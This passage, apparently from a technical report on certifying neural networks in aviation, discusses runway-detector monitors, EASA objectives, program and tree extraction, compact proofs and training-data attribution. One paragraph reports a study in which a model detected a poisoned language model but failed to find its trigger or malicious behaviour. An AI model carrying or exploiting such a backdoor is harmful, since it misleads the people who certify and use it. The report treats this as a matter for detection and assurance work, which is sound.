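The constant b can't be positive and no βⱼ can be negative, so the monitor treats an image as untrustworthy by default and each active atom can only add trust. With invented values of b = −2 and two atoms worth 1.5 each, the probability is 12% with neither atom active, 38% with one and 73% with both. Fitting includes a penalty that sets most βⱼ to zero. At the reported setting, about 34 atoms remain, and 78% of them are content. A reviewer could read all of these weights, which is unusual for a check on a neural network, and would find that about seven of the atoms that add trust are style atoms.

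The monitor's AUROC was 0.96, meaning it had a 96% chance of giving a randomly chosen in-scope image a higher probability than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one. Guessing would score 0.5. The out-of-scope images were crops placed so that all four corners of the runway were outside the frame. The monitor can therefore usually detect whether there is a runway to measure, which would help if the separate runway finder pointed the network at the wrong place. But the team motivated the monitor with images that look valid and still make the network fail, and it didn't test such images as a separate group. The test images with large errors were suitable candidates, and the team could have checked whether the monitor gave them lower probabilities.

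The monitor would probably miss the painted marking too. If the network reports a false runway because the marking resembles threshold stripes, the stripe atoms are active and increase the monitor's trust in the output. The monitor can detect when expected features are absent, but not when they are present for the wrong reason.

Valentin and colleagues see an advantage over monitors that only flag unusual images, because theirs also identifies which content atoms failed to activate. But a summary can have at most eight active atoms, so at least 26 of the 34 are inactive on every image, including the good ones. For a specific diagnosis, engineers would also need to know which atoms' inactivity is abnormal.

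The evaluation is not fully independent either. The team fitted the dictionary to embeddings from the test images, then used 70% of the same images to fit the monitor and 30% to evaluate it. The effect on the AUROC is probably small, because the dictionary has under 200,000 numbers and was fitted to about 91 million, without using information about which images were out of scope. An authority could still object that the team used the test images to build the tool it then tested on them.

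A landing system would have checks besides the monitor. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a system that tests whether the reported corners are geometrically consistent and compares the resulting position with satellite navigation and the instrument landing system. Some of these checks would also catch many images without a runway, but the Stanford team did not measure how many more its monitor would catch. The other navigation sources are independent of the network, whereas the monitor reads the same embeddings as the head and could share its mistakes.

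### EASA's "situation representation"

Valentin and colleagues say that EASA's guidance requires a learned system to build and monitor its own situation representation. They interpret this representation as the network's internal features, and cite objectives HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05 from Issue 02. EXP-05 already covers input monitoring, and EXP-06 and EXP-07 cover output monitoring, so on this reading their monitor fills the gap between them by monitoring the internal features.

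The objectives don't fit that reading well. They come from the human-AI teaming section of EASA's human factors guidance, which is separate from learning assurance. EASA introduces "situation representation" as the machine equivalent of a pilot's situation awareness. It covers the state of the environment, the system and the user, processed so that the system can project what will happen next. To meet HF-01, the applicant should give the system long enough access to the relevant parameters and a computer fast enough to process them. HF-03 concerns an understanding of the situation that the system shares with the user and can change at the user's request. Under HF-05, the system monitors the situation and the user's actions so that it can propose a better plan. None of the three requires monitoring a network's activations.

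EASA applies these objectives to Level 2B, where a person and a system negotiate and share tasks, and gives a virtual co-pilot as an example. A network that locates runway corners in single images does not represent the pilot or the next few minutes. It could be one component of such a co-pilot, and its embeddings would then contribute to the co-pilot's situation representation, but the objectives would apply to the whole system. Their wording may also change, since EASA still described Issue 03 as a proposal in September 2026.

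The explainability objectives are a better regulatory basis for the study. An applicant could submit the atoms and the reliance scores under EXP-03 as a method for explaining the model as a whole. EASA could accept this evidence but would not require it, contrary to the abstract's claim.

### What a reviewer could use

The study helps most with letting a reviewer read the design. Because the head is so simple, multiplying its weights by the dictionary gives a table of 2,048 numbers, each measuring how strongly one atom attracts or repels the estimate of one corner. Once somebody had named the atoms, a reviewer could look up what attracts the estimate of the left threshold corner and object if it were a texture. But the table would cover only the last step, and the study does not examine how the transformer computes the embeddings from the pixels.

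It helps less in showing that something implements each requirement. Valentin and colleagues suggest that engineers should eventually specify which atoms ought to be content for a given task. A list written before training would resemble a set of low-level requirements, and engineers could check the fitted atoms against it. In this study, however, the team named the atoms only after seeing them.

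The gaps for unintended function are the style atoms, the variance that the dictionary doesn't reproduce, and rare atoms with reliance scores near zero. Valentin and colleagues list a coverage analysis of the dictionary among the steps towards certification-ready evidence.

Locating the effect of a change would require comparing atoms before and after retraining. The team has five networks that differ only in their training run, but has not yet compared their atoms. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to driving models trained end to end, describes a variant in which every direction must be a weighted average of recorded activations. This constraint might make directions easier to match between two versions of a network.

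## Replacing a network with readable code or a proof

The Stanford team described part of what the runway network computes without changing the network. A more literal way to restore traceability is to produce something a reviewer can treat as code. Researchers have extracted programs from trained networks, built networks with named intermediate steps, and used explanations of how a network works to prove claims about its performance.

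A manufacturer could install an extracted program in place of the network, and engineers could then trace and test the program as ordinary software without analyzing the network. Or the manufacturer could keep the network on the aircraft and submit the program as an explanation of the network. That explanation would be wrong for every input on which the program and the network give different outputs.

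### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of nested `if` statements. Each internal node compares an input with a threshold, and each leaf gives an output. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that extracts such trees from networks trained to control something. It needs the network, a simulator, and an estimate of the total reward that would follow each possible action. It then works in a loop:

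1. Run the network in the simulator and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Fit a tree to these records, giving more weight to states where the worst action would cost much more than the network's own.
3. Let the tree control the simulator. Its mistakes lead to new states, and VIPER records what the network would have done in them.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, fit another tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

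On the video game Pong, this method produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. The largest tree, which controlled a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

A tree of this kind makes structural coverage meaningful again. The Pong tree has 384 comparisons and 385 leaves, so 385 tests can exercise every branch. Coverage analysis would reveal any branch that no requirements-based test reaches, as it did with the `maint_mode` line.

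Bastani and colleagues also showed that a reviewer can check and repair an extracted tree. They extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong whose physics they knew exactly, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver, a program that searches for inputs that break a stated rule, then found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The researchers found the part of the tree that chose a clearly bad action and added one node to override it. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The network did not have this fault, although the researchers could not tell whether it had others. Anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed to the network a fault that the extraction introduced.

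This success has limits. The Pong network worked from screen images, but the tree takes seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, so something else still has to find the ball in the picture. For a runway detector, finding the runway in the picture is the whole function. Trees also get large quickly as they get deeper. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracted trees with 50 inputs that each had about 1,800 comparisons at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules behind a single decision, but that people cannot work through a deep tree. A reviewer would have to ask why each of 1,800 thresholds has its value. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) adds that when no tree imitates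 the network well, the extracted tree also performs poorly.

### What 99.9% agreement leaves open

If a tree agrees with a network on 99.9% of decisions and the system makes ten decisions a second, the two disagree on 36 of the 36,000 decisions made each hour. The table shows how this number changes with the rate of agreement. The last column uses the standard rule that if n independent samples all agree, one can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 3/n.

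| Agreement | Disagreements per hour | Samples needed, all agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,600 | 30 |
| 99.9% | 36 | 3,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.36 | 300,000 |
| 99.999997% | 0.001 | 100 million |

If the aircraft runs the tree, the 36 disagreements don't matter in themselves, because the tree only has to meet the requirements, and in some of those cases it may be right and the network wrong. If the aircraft runs the network, the logic that ran in those 36 cases is not what the reviewer approved. The disagreements might also be consecutive, in which case they would last 3.6 seconds, during which an aircraft descending at 700 ft per minute loses 42 ft.

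The rate of agreement also does not measure how much each disagreement matters. Bastani and colleagues constructed a problem in which one policy differs from the best one at a single step and receives no reward, while another differs at nearly every step and receives almost the full reward. This matters for finding unintended function. If the painted marking appears in one image in 10,000, a program that copies everything about the runway detector except its response to the marking agrees with it 99.99% of the time. The program would look like an excellent explanation but omit the behaviour that the reviewer needs to find.

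An exact conversion has no such gap. A unit that replaces negative values with zero either outputs zero or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so once we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) turned small control networks into equivalent decision trees and removed redundant branches. Formal checks then ran up to 21 times faster on one benchmark and twice as fast on another. But an exact tree does not explain the numbers it takes from the network. For example, the tree for the single unit that computes the gear warning would test whether 0.83x₁ + 1.27x₂ exceeds 1.6, with no reason given for those values.

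### Decompiling a network into a program

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) went beyond trees and produced Python programs with loops and variables. Their method, MIPS, starts from examples of a task, such as pairs of binary numbers with their sums. It uses a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and stores its memory in a short list of numbers called the hidden state.

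1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test answer right.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler equivalent form, and round those that are almost whole numbers.
3. Collect the hidden states. If they fall into tight clusters, label each cluster with bits or integers. The network then becomes a table that gives the next state for each state and input.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table, and put them in a Python loop.

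For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. The program used the method taught in school. The output digit is 1 when the two input digits and the carry sum to an odd number, and the next carry is 1 when they sum to at least two. The researchers proved that this program adds any two binary numbers, including ones longer than any in the test set. A reviewer could trace both rules to a requirement for addition.

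MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks on lists of 10 or 20 integers or bits, and no task needed a hidden state of more than 81 numbers. Some failures came from noise that blurred the clusters. Others came from networks that stored information as continuous quantities, which is a serious limit for avionics, where altitude, distance and contrast are all continuous. Extracted code is also not automatically readable. Without the second step, the program for adding up the last five numbers contained starting values such as 198 and 483 and lines such as `next_a = -b+c+190`. The second step reduced it to a program that stored the last five numbers and added them.

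#### From recurrent networks to transformers

Two years later, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did something similar for small transformers of one to four layers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first replaced the network's normalisation steps with linear approximations. The result translates exactly into D-RASP, a small language whose operations mirror a transformer's, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging over them. They then deleted lines that hardly affected the output and, where they could, replaced learned matrices with named operations such as "equal".

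The deletion matters because the exact translation grows exponentially with the network's depth. The translation of a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines. After deletion, three lines remained, which count the characters and output the most common one.

Huang and colleagues decompiled networks into readable code for eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, such as correctly nested brackets. None of the networks that failed on inputs longer than those in their training data could be decompiled. A failed decompilation might therefore be a sign that a network relies on shortcuts, although the researchers note that their method can also miss a simple program that exists.

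They counted a decompiled program as faithful if it gave the network's full answer on at least 90% of inputs. That threshold is reasonable for testing whether trained networks contain simple algorithms at all, but much too low for a program that explains a network in service.

#### Language models that read weights

General-purpose language models can now attempt the same job directly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models independently turned the weights of a network that plays the game Breakout into Python. In all 49,189 game states tested, the Python chose the same action as the network.

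This is a striking match, but the network's weights were written by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, not trained, and Goworek and colleagues say that such networks behave like compiled programs. The two models were therefore recovering an existing design, which is much easier than finding one in trained weights. If the 49,189 states were a random sample of play, even a perfect match on them would not rule out about two disagreements an hour at ten decisions a second.

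The results on trained networks are weaker. Astra identified almost perfectly which game a network played, mostly by reading the first layer. In all 10 runs, it also picked out a small language model poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. A certification authority would learn that something was wrong with the model, but not what the malicious behaviour was. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image networks as text. The study concluded that Claude recognised familiar patterns, and found no evidence that it could trace an arbitrary network.

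### Networks built around named concepts

Before training a network, developers can also design it to be readable. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first turns an image into scores for human-named concepts, then computes its output from those scores alone, usually with a simple formula. Developers traditionally train it on images labelled with both the concepts and the correct outputs.

A runway detector of this kind might score "long converging edges" and "row of stripes" from 0 to 1, and report a runway when

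2 × edges + 2 × stripes > 3

A real runway that scores 0.9 for both stripes and edges gets 3.6, and the system reports it. The painted marking might score 0.9 for stripes but only 0.1 for edges, so it gets 2.0 and the system does not report it. A reviewer can compare this formula with a low-level requirement. The trace breaks one level further down, at the part of the network that scores stripes, because nobody can refine "score high when a row of stripes is visible" into code. Engineers can at least test that part separately, with images labelled for stripes.

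Readable models used to be less accurate. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that forcing everything through the concepts often makes a model less accurate than an ordinary network. Some developers recover the lost accuracy by adding unlabelled units beside the concepts, but the output then depends partly on something nobody has named. The paper's method instead trains the bottleneck to imitate an ordinary network. *AnyBottle* (2026), which needs no hand-labelled concepts, reports matching or beating the ordinary network it learned from on four of six image datasets and coming within two percentage points on the other two.

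The task in these datasets is to assign one label to each photograph. Finding a runway's corners to within two pixels requires exact positions, which a short list of concept scores could easily lose. The hand-labelled version has an advantage for certification because engineers can write the list of concepts before training, as they would write requirements. Concepts chosen automatically need the same review as any other recovered design.

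Another problem is leakage, in which a concept's score also carries information about something else. Suppose the stripes score is usually 0.90 on satellite images and 0.97 on simulator images. Both mean that stripes are present, but the second stage could use the difference to tell the sources apart. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that aims to reduce leakage, and reports better classification on bird photographs than earlier bottleneck models. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove such differences completely, but might reduce accuracy.

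Because their sparse language models are inefficient, Gao and colleagues experimented with "bridges", linear maps that convert between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a sparse one trained alongside it. Engineers could then read the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. But the ordinary model would still be in service, so the engineers would have to measure how much the two differ. *Weights to Code* (2026) combines the two strategies by extracting programs from a transformer built for that purpose.

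### Proofs that depend on an explanation

A proof leaves the network in place and guarantees something about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained tiny one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

They first worked out the mechanism. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 30 and 31, then 31 gets roughly 77% of the attention and the network outputs 31. They turned this account into proofs, each made up of a program that computes a number b from the weights and a mathematical argument that b is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a network therefore proves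 that its accuracy is at least b. The length of the proof is the number of operations the program performs.

| Proof | What it uses from the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing. It runs every input. | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network splits into three separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. | 34 million | 95.3% |
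| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends mainly on the size of each number. | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with looser bounds on sums | The same | 2 million | 34.9% |

The figures are averages over 151 networks that differ in their random seeds. Across 102 proof strategies, proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter. Gross and colleagues measured how much a proof left unexplained by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour. The count was about a billion for brute force, about 16,000 for the cubic proof, and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter ones. The shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees because they replaced parts of the network with approximations. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees were stronger for networks that matched the approximation more closely. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and the clearest trend accounted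 for 41% of the variation.

Compact proofs matter for job 2 because they account for the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. A circuit study sets that part aside, while a compact proof assumes that it behaves as badly as possible. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy therefore means that an unintended function, wherever it is in the weights, can give wrong answers on at most 4.7% of inputs, or about 790,000. The bound is loose, since the true number of errors averaged about 13,000, and it doesn't identify the inputs, but neither circuits nor extracted programs provide such a bound.

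The same worst-case reasoning makes proofs about larger networks difficult. Suppose each layer can at most double an incoming error and adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers, the proof has to allow for an error of 10.23, even if most of the errors cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

Later work has extended the method in small steps. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine reorderings of four or five objects, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. An authority could use the same kind of comparison to choose between incompatible explanations of one network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covered a layer of ordinary neurons, which the transformers of Gross and colleagues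 did not have. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess mechanistic explanations produced by any method.

People had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to generate one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the bound was informative for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model. Estimating performance from the weights, without proving it, can avoid the worst-case assumptions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for networks with random weights, but lists trained networks as a key challenge, along with inputs known only through examples, a category that includes runway images.

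### The sizes and tasks where each has worked

| Mechanism | Tasks | Largest success | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Games and control, with named numbers as inputs | 9,757 nodes, scoring 4% below the network | A way to get those numbers from images |
| MIPS | Lists of bits or integers | 32 of 62 tasks | Continuous quantities |
| Transformer decompiling | Algorithms and formal languages on strings | Four layers, at 90% agreement or better | Closer agreement and larger networks |
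| Language models reading weights | A Breakout network that another model wrote | All 49,189 tested states | Trained networks |
| Concept bottlenecks | Labelling photographs | Accuracy equal to ordinary networks on most of six datasets | A trace inside each concept detector |
| Compact proofs | Exact mathematical tasks | One-layer transformers with 16.8 million inputs | Networks with many layers |

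None of these mechanisms has produced traceable code for a function that takes a camera image as input. The helicopter weight estimator looks like a better candidate, since its 350 inputs are readings with physical names. The network's average error is 1.1 percentage points below the 3% limit, or 110 kg for a ten-tonne helicopter. An extracted program that differed from the network by less than that on average would still meet the requirement on the same data, and it could replace the network in flight.

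### Whether engineers could have written the code themselves

One objection to replacing a network with readable code is that engineers would presumably have written such code if it could do the job. This follows from Aravantinos and Diehl's point that developers turn to networks when nobody has managed to break a function down. Extracting code from the network would then give either code that engineers could have written anyway or code too large to read.

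Much of the evidence fits this. MIPS rediscovered schoolbook addition. The programs Huang and colleagues extracted often matched algorithms theorists had already proposed, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight. An engineer would not have written the 9,757-node tree, but could not read it either.

Michaud and colleagues reply that a network learns without human hints and so could find an entirely new algorithm. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, could not. But programmers already know how to do those tasks, so the result does not show that extraction can produce programs that engineers could not write. Finding new algorithms this way is still plausible, because a good decomposition can be easy to check even when it is hard to invent. It would be most valuable in perception.

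Engineers sometimes do have an algorithm but cannot run it on board, as with Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude function. Bastani and colleagues extracted a three-node decision tree directly from a conventional controller that balances a pole on a cart, and proved that the tree keeps the pole stable within a stated region. An applicant with a trusted but slow algorithm could try the same, and would then have no network to explain.

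## Tracing behaviour back to the training data

Nobody has extracted readable code or a short proof from a network that finds runways in camera images, but people can inspect the images used to train it. If a reviewer could reliably identify which of those images led to a particular behaviour, an engineer could trace a false runway report back to specific training examples, much as an investigator traces the gear warning back to `[LLR-118]`.

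In certification documents, "data traceability" means a record of where each image came from and what people did to it. Training-data attribution, by contrast, is a calculation that estimates how a model's behaviour would change if developers removed or reweighted particular training examples.

### What the records cover

Under objective DA-04, EASA expects applicants to write data quality requirements. These cover:

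- the origin of the data and every step from there to its final use;
- the labelling process;
- accuracy, resolution and format;
- protection against corruption;
- completeness and representativeness;
- the independence of the training, validation and test sets.

Objectives DM-01 to DM-07 apply these requirements to data collection, labelling, preparation, division into sets and verification. One anticipated means of compliance, DM-07-4, is to provide an unambiguous trace from the data sets to the source data, including intermediate versions, and to make every operation reproducible.

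A record might show that image 48,213 came from flight 112, that version 3 of a script cropped it, that annotator 7 labelled it, and that it supports the requirement for images at dusk. The image may still have had no noticeable effect on the network.

EASA also wants evidence that the data are complete. One method it suggests is to divide the input space into boxes, using ranges of each operating parameter, and count the examples in each box. Ten parameters with four ranges each give 1,048,576 boxes, so a dataset of a million images would leave some empty. EASA acknowledges that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work, case by case.

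Objective LM-11 comes closer to attribution. It calls for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, and EASA lists replaced data points, noise and labelling errors among the possible causes of instability. To find out what a labelling error does, engineers have to retrain the network or estimate what retraining would do.

### Removing one example

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to train the network again without it and compare the outputs. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and testing each of a million images this way would take a million trainings. An influence function estimates the result from the original trained network.

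Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Removing example z shifts θ by about

(1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z)

∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of that example's loss, which measures how strongly the example pulls on each parameter. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, so the same pull moves a parameter further where the loss is flat. Multiplying the parameter shift by the gradient of one output gives the estimated effect on that output.

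A model with a single parameter, θ, shows the calculation. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss for each number z is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the second derivative is 1. For the removal of 10, the formula gives a shift of −6/4 = −1.5, so the estimated new mean is 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

| Number removed | New mean after retraining | Influence estimate |
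|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 |

The formula still divides by four when only three numbers remain, so every estimated shift has the right direction but is a quarter too small. For a mean, this shortfall equals the share of the data removed, so it is negligible when one example in a million is removed and substantial when a fifth of the dataset is.

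### From a mean to a neural network

The loss in this example is convex, meaning it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) explain in *MAGIC* that influence functions have a simple closed form for convex problems and often predict retraining almost perfectly. A neural network's loss has many low points. Where training ends up depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples, and training usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, so the formula's starting assumption fails.

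The Hessian is also too large to use directly, because a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it. EK-FAC, a method from 2018 that researchers applied to influence functions in 2023, breaks the curvature of each layer into smaller matrices that a computer can invert. TRAK, also from 2023, multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix to compress it, estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients, and averages over several trained models.

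Earlier tests of such approximations on deep networks were discouraging, and a 2021 paper by Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence functions in deep learning fragile in its title. The results of Ilyas and Engstrom suggest that much of the trouble came from the approximations. Their method, MAGIC, calculates the influence function exactly for a particular training run. It gives each example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 when the example is in the dataset and 0 when it is absent, and then works out how the final output depends on each weight:

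1. Train the network with a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples, keeping what is needed to recover each intermediate state.
2. Start from the finished network and calculate how the output depends on its parameters.
3. Go back one training step, and calculate how much the examples used in that step contributed to the output.
4. Repeat until the first step, then add up each example's contributions.

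The result is still a straight-line estimate. Even an exact influence calculation on the four numbers gives 2.5, because the error comes from extending the line from wᵢ = 1 to wᵢ = 0.

MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight causes only a small change in its influence. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the calculation leaves out what the network learned from the data in those steps.

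### How researchers grade the estimates

Researchers usually evaluate training data attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain the network on each, and record one output, such as the loss on a test image. They also predict each output from the attribution scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many test examples.

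A rank correlation ignores the size of the shifts. In the table of means, the estimates put the four removals in the correct order, so they would score a perfect 1 even though each estimated shift is a quarter too small. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, and had to rescale them before plotting. An engineer who wants to know whether a detector's confidence would drop from 0.9 to 0.8 or to 0.2 needs the size as well as the order.

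Recent results vary widely.

| Method | Network | Data removed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Small image classifier (CIFAR-10 photographs) | Random 1% | 0.96; earlier methods 0.25 |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, a language model, during fine-tuning | Random 1% | 0.97; earlier methods no better than guessing |
| EK-FAC, averaged over ten models | GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters | Random half | 0.464 |
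| AdamW-influence | GPT-2 small | One sequence out of 512 | 0.845; MAGIC 0.833 |

The third row comes from *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026), and the fourth from *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). AdamW-influence follows the training run, as MAGIC does, and accounts for the internal state of AdamW, a common training algorithm. The rows are not directly comparable, because removing half of the data is a much harder test than removing one sequence. MAGIC's score falls as the share of data removed rises to 20%.

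#### One network or the average network

The high scores in the table also depend on holding the randomness of training fixed. Otherwise, two training runs on identical data produce different networks, and no attribution method can predict the difference from the data.

Vary and colleagues compared how much a network's output depends on the random seed and on the training data. They trained networks on 300 random halves of the CIFAR-10 images, 40 times each, for a total of 12,000 trainings. For the typical test image, changing the seed produced 3.43 times as much variance in the output as changing which half of the images was used. On two language tasks the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39, probably because those networks all started from the same pretrained weights.

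Seed noise also lowers the measured score of a good method. If λ is the ratio and researchers average R trainings for each subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

With λ = 3.43, a perfect method would appear to score 0.48 with one training run per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. The formula uses the ordinary correlation, and the rank version behaves similarly. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate the noise from two training runs per subset and correct for it, which cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of two to five.

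The average behaviour of all the networks that the same data might have produced matters for judging the training process, but a question about a false runway concerns the one network installed on the aircraft. Ilyas and Engstrom's version of the problem, which fixes the seed and the order of examples, is therefore the right one for certification. Applicants can use it only if they kept those details, and EASA's requirement for reproducible data operations and its objective on reproducible training (LM-07-SL) both encourage them to do so.

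#### Cost and scale

For one output, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the network, about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor in the CIFAR-10 test. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long for one output, but their running time hardly grows with the number of outputs, while MAGIC's grows in proportion to it.

Other methods are designed to answer many queries about large models. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores a compressed gradient for every training example. On GPT-2 small, EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.39 but took 20 hours to answer 487 queries. LoRIF answered them in under five minutes with an LDS of 0.34, using 511 GiB of storage. With 4 GiB, it took three seconds, but its LDS fell to 0.14.

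Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Calculating an LDS requires retraining the model many times, which isn't feasible at that size, so they measured how much one extra training step on the retrieved examples raised the probability of the model's answer. LoRIF scored 0.39% and an older method 0.18%, but this doesn't show that either method would predict the effect of retraining. Liu and colleagues used the largest model so far, with 110 billion parameters, but only to test speed, on four processors with 512 training sequences. Their accuracy tests stop at seven billion parameters.

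These limits matter less for avionics. A network that has to run on an avionics processor is small enough to retrain many times, so an applicant could often check an attribution directly.

### Influence spread over many examples

A runway detector might learn to rely on a painted marking from 100 images in a training set of a million. Removing any one of them leaves 99 from which the detector can learn the same thing, so each image has a tiny effect that is easily lost in the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

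Adding up the scores of individual training examples doesn't always give the effect of removing them as a group. Suppose a program labels a new image by copying the label of the most similar training image. If the dataset contains two nearly identical images of the marking, removing either one changes nothing, because the program uses the other. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, so the effects sum to zero, but removing both images could change the answer. Ilyas and Engstrom note that essentially all known attribution methods add up scores in this way.

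The LDS hardly tests this case. A random 1% of a million images would include about one of the 100 with the marking, so a method could predict the effects of random removals very well and still be wrong about the effect of removing all 100. To test that removal, engineers would have to pick out the images with the marking, which they would do only if they already suspected that the marking mattered.

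### Whether the data can stand in for a design

The best argument for a data-based trace is that documents and attribution together seem to bridge the gap between requirements and weights, which no other method does. Documents link a requirement to the images that support it, through something like the domain coverage model that Aravantinos and Diehl proposed, and attribution links those images to the network's behaviour. The trace also starts from the training data, which is everything that shaped the network apart from its architecture and learning configuration, whereas a circuit leaves some of the network's behaviour unexplained.

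Aravantinos and Diehl dismissed links from weights to data in 2018 because a reviewer could not interpret an individual neuron. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) weakens that objection by tracing units of a language model that researchers can already interpret. It reduces the computation needed by limiting the influence calculation to the parameters of one mechanism. The paper checks its results by retraining models of up to 160 million parameters, and reports that the computation needed for tracing grows roughly in proportion to model size, up to seven billion parameters. A reviewer could then interpret both the unit and the training data linked to it, provided that the description of the unit was right.

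But suppose the chain works perfectly for a false runway report. It shows that image 48,213 strongly influenced the report, and that the image is in the dataset to meet a requirement for images at dusk. Both links are correct, yet they do not justify the behaviour. A reviewer can compare the gear warning's code with LLR-118, but the requirement for dusk images does not specify how a detector should recognise a runway.

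The labels don't specify the missing rule either. Many different rules can fit the same million labelled images. If every image with a particular marking also contains a runway, one of those rules is that the marking means a runway. Every label would be correct, so a reviewer who checked them all would find no mistake.

Finding an influential example also doesn't show what the network learned from it. Image 48,213 might show a marking, threshold stripes, two long edges and a low sun, but its score is a single number for the whole image. Engineers could look for something that the most influential images have in common. If the marking appears in all of them, the engineers have a good lead, but they might equally find that the low sun does.

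Missing data are a harder problem, because an attribution method can only rank examples that exist. If a pedestrian detector misses a wheelchair user because its training data contained none, the method will still return a list, perhaps of people sitting on benches, and nothing in the list will show that the cause was missing data. EASA's count of examples per box can reveal such a gap, but only if somebody made wheelchair use one of the parameters. EASA says that nobody can codify all the possible backgrounds in images, and recommends statistical comparisons of whole datasets for such cases.

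### Where attribution is still useful

#### Finding wrong labels

Suppose the 10 in the earlier example was a typing error for 1.0. An engineer who checked the numbers in order of influence would look at it first, since its estimated effect on the mean is 1.5 and the next largest is 0.75. The same approach works when a detector misses a runway in an image. Engineers can rank the training images by how much each one raised the loss on that image, then check the labels of the worst few hundred instead of a million.

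Because a person checks each label, the estimate only has to be good enough to rank the errors near the top. EASA asks for special attention to labelling errors under DM-07, so the results would clearly belong in an application. A high score does not prove that a label is wrong. The label may be correct, and a rare example that is especially important for training, such as the only runway in snow, can look just like a mistake. Liu and colleagues mention debugging as an application, and Li and colleagues mention diagnosing deliberately corrupted data, but their main accuracy figures measure agreement with retraining, not how well the methods find bad labels.

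#### Judging the effect of a change

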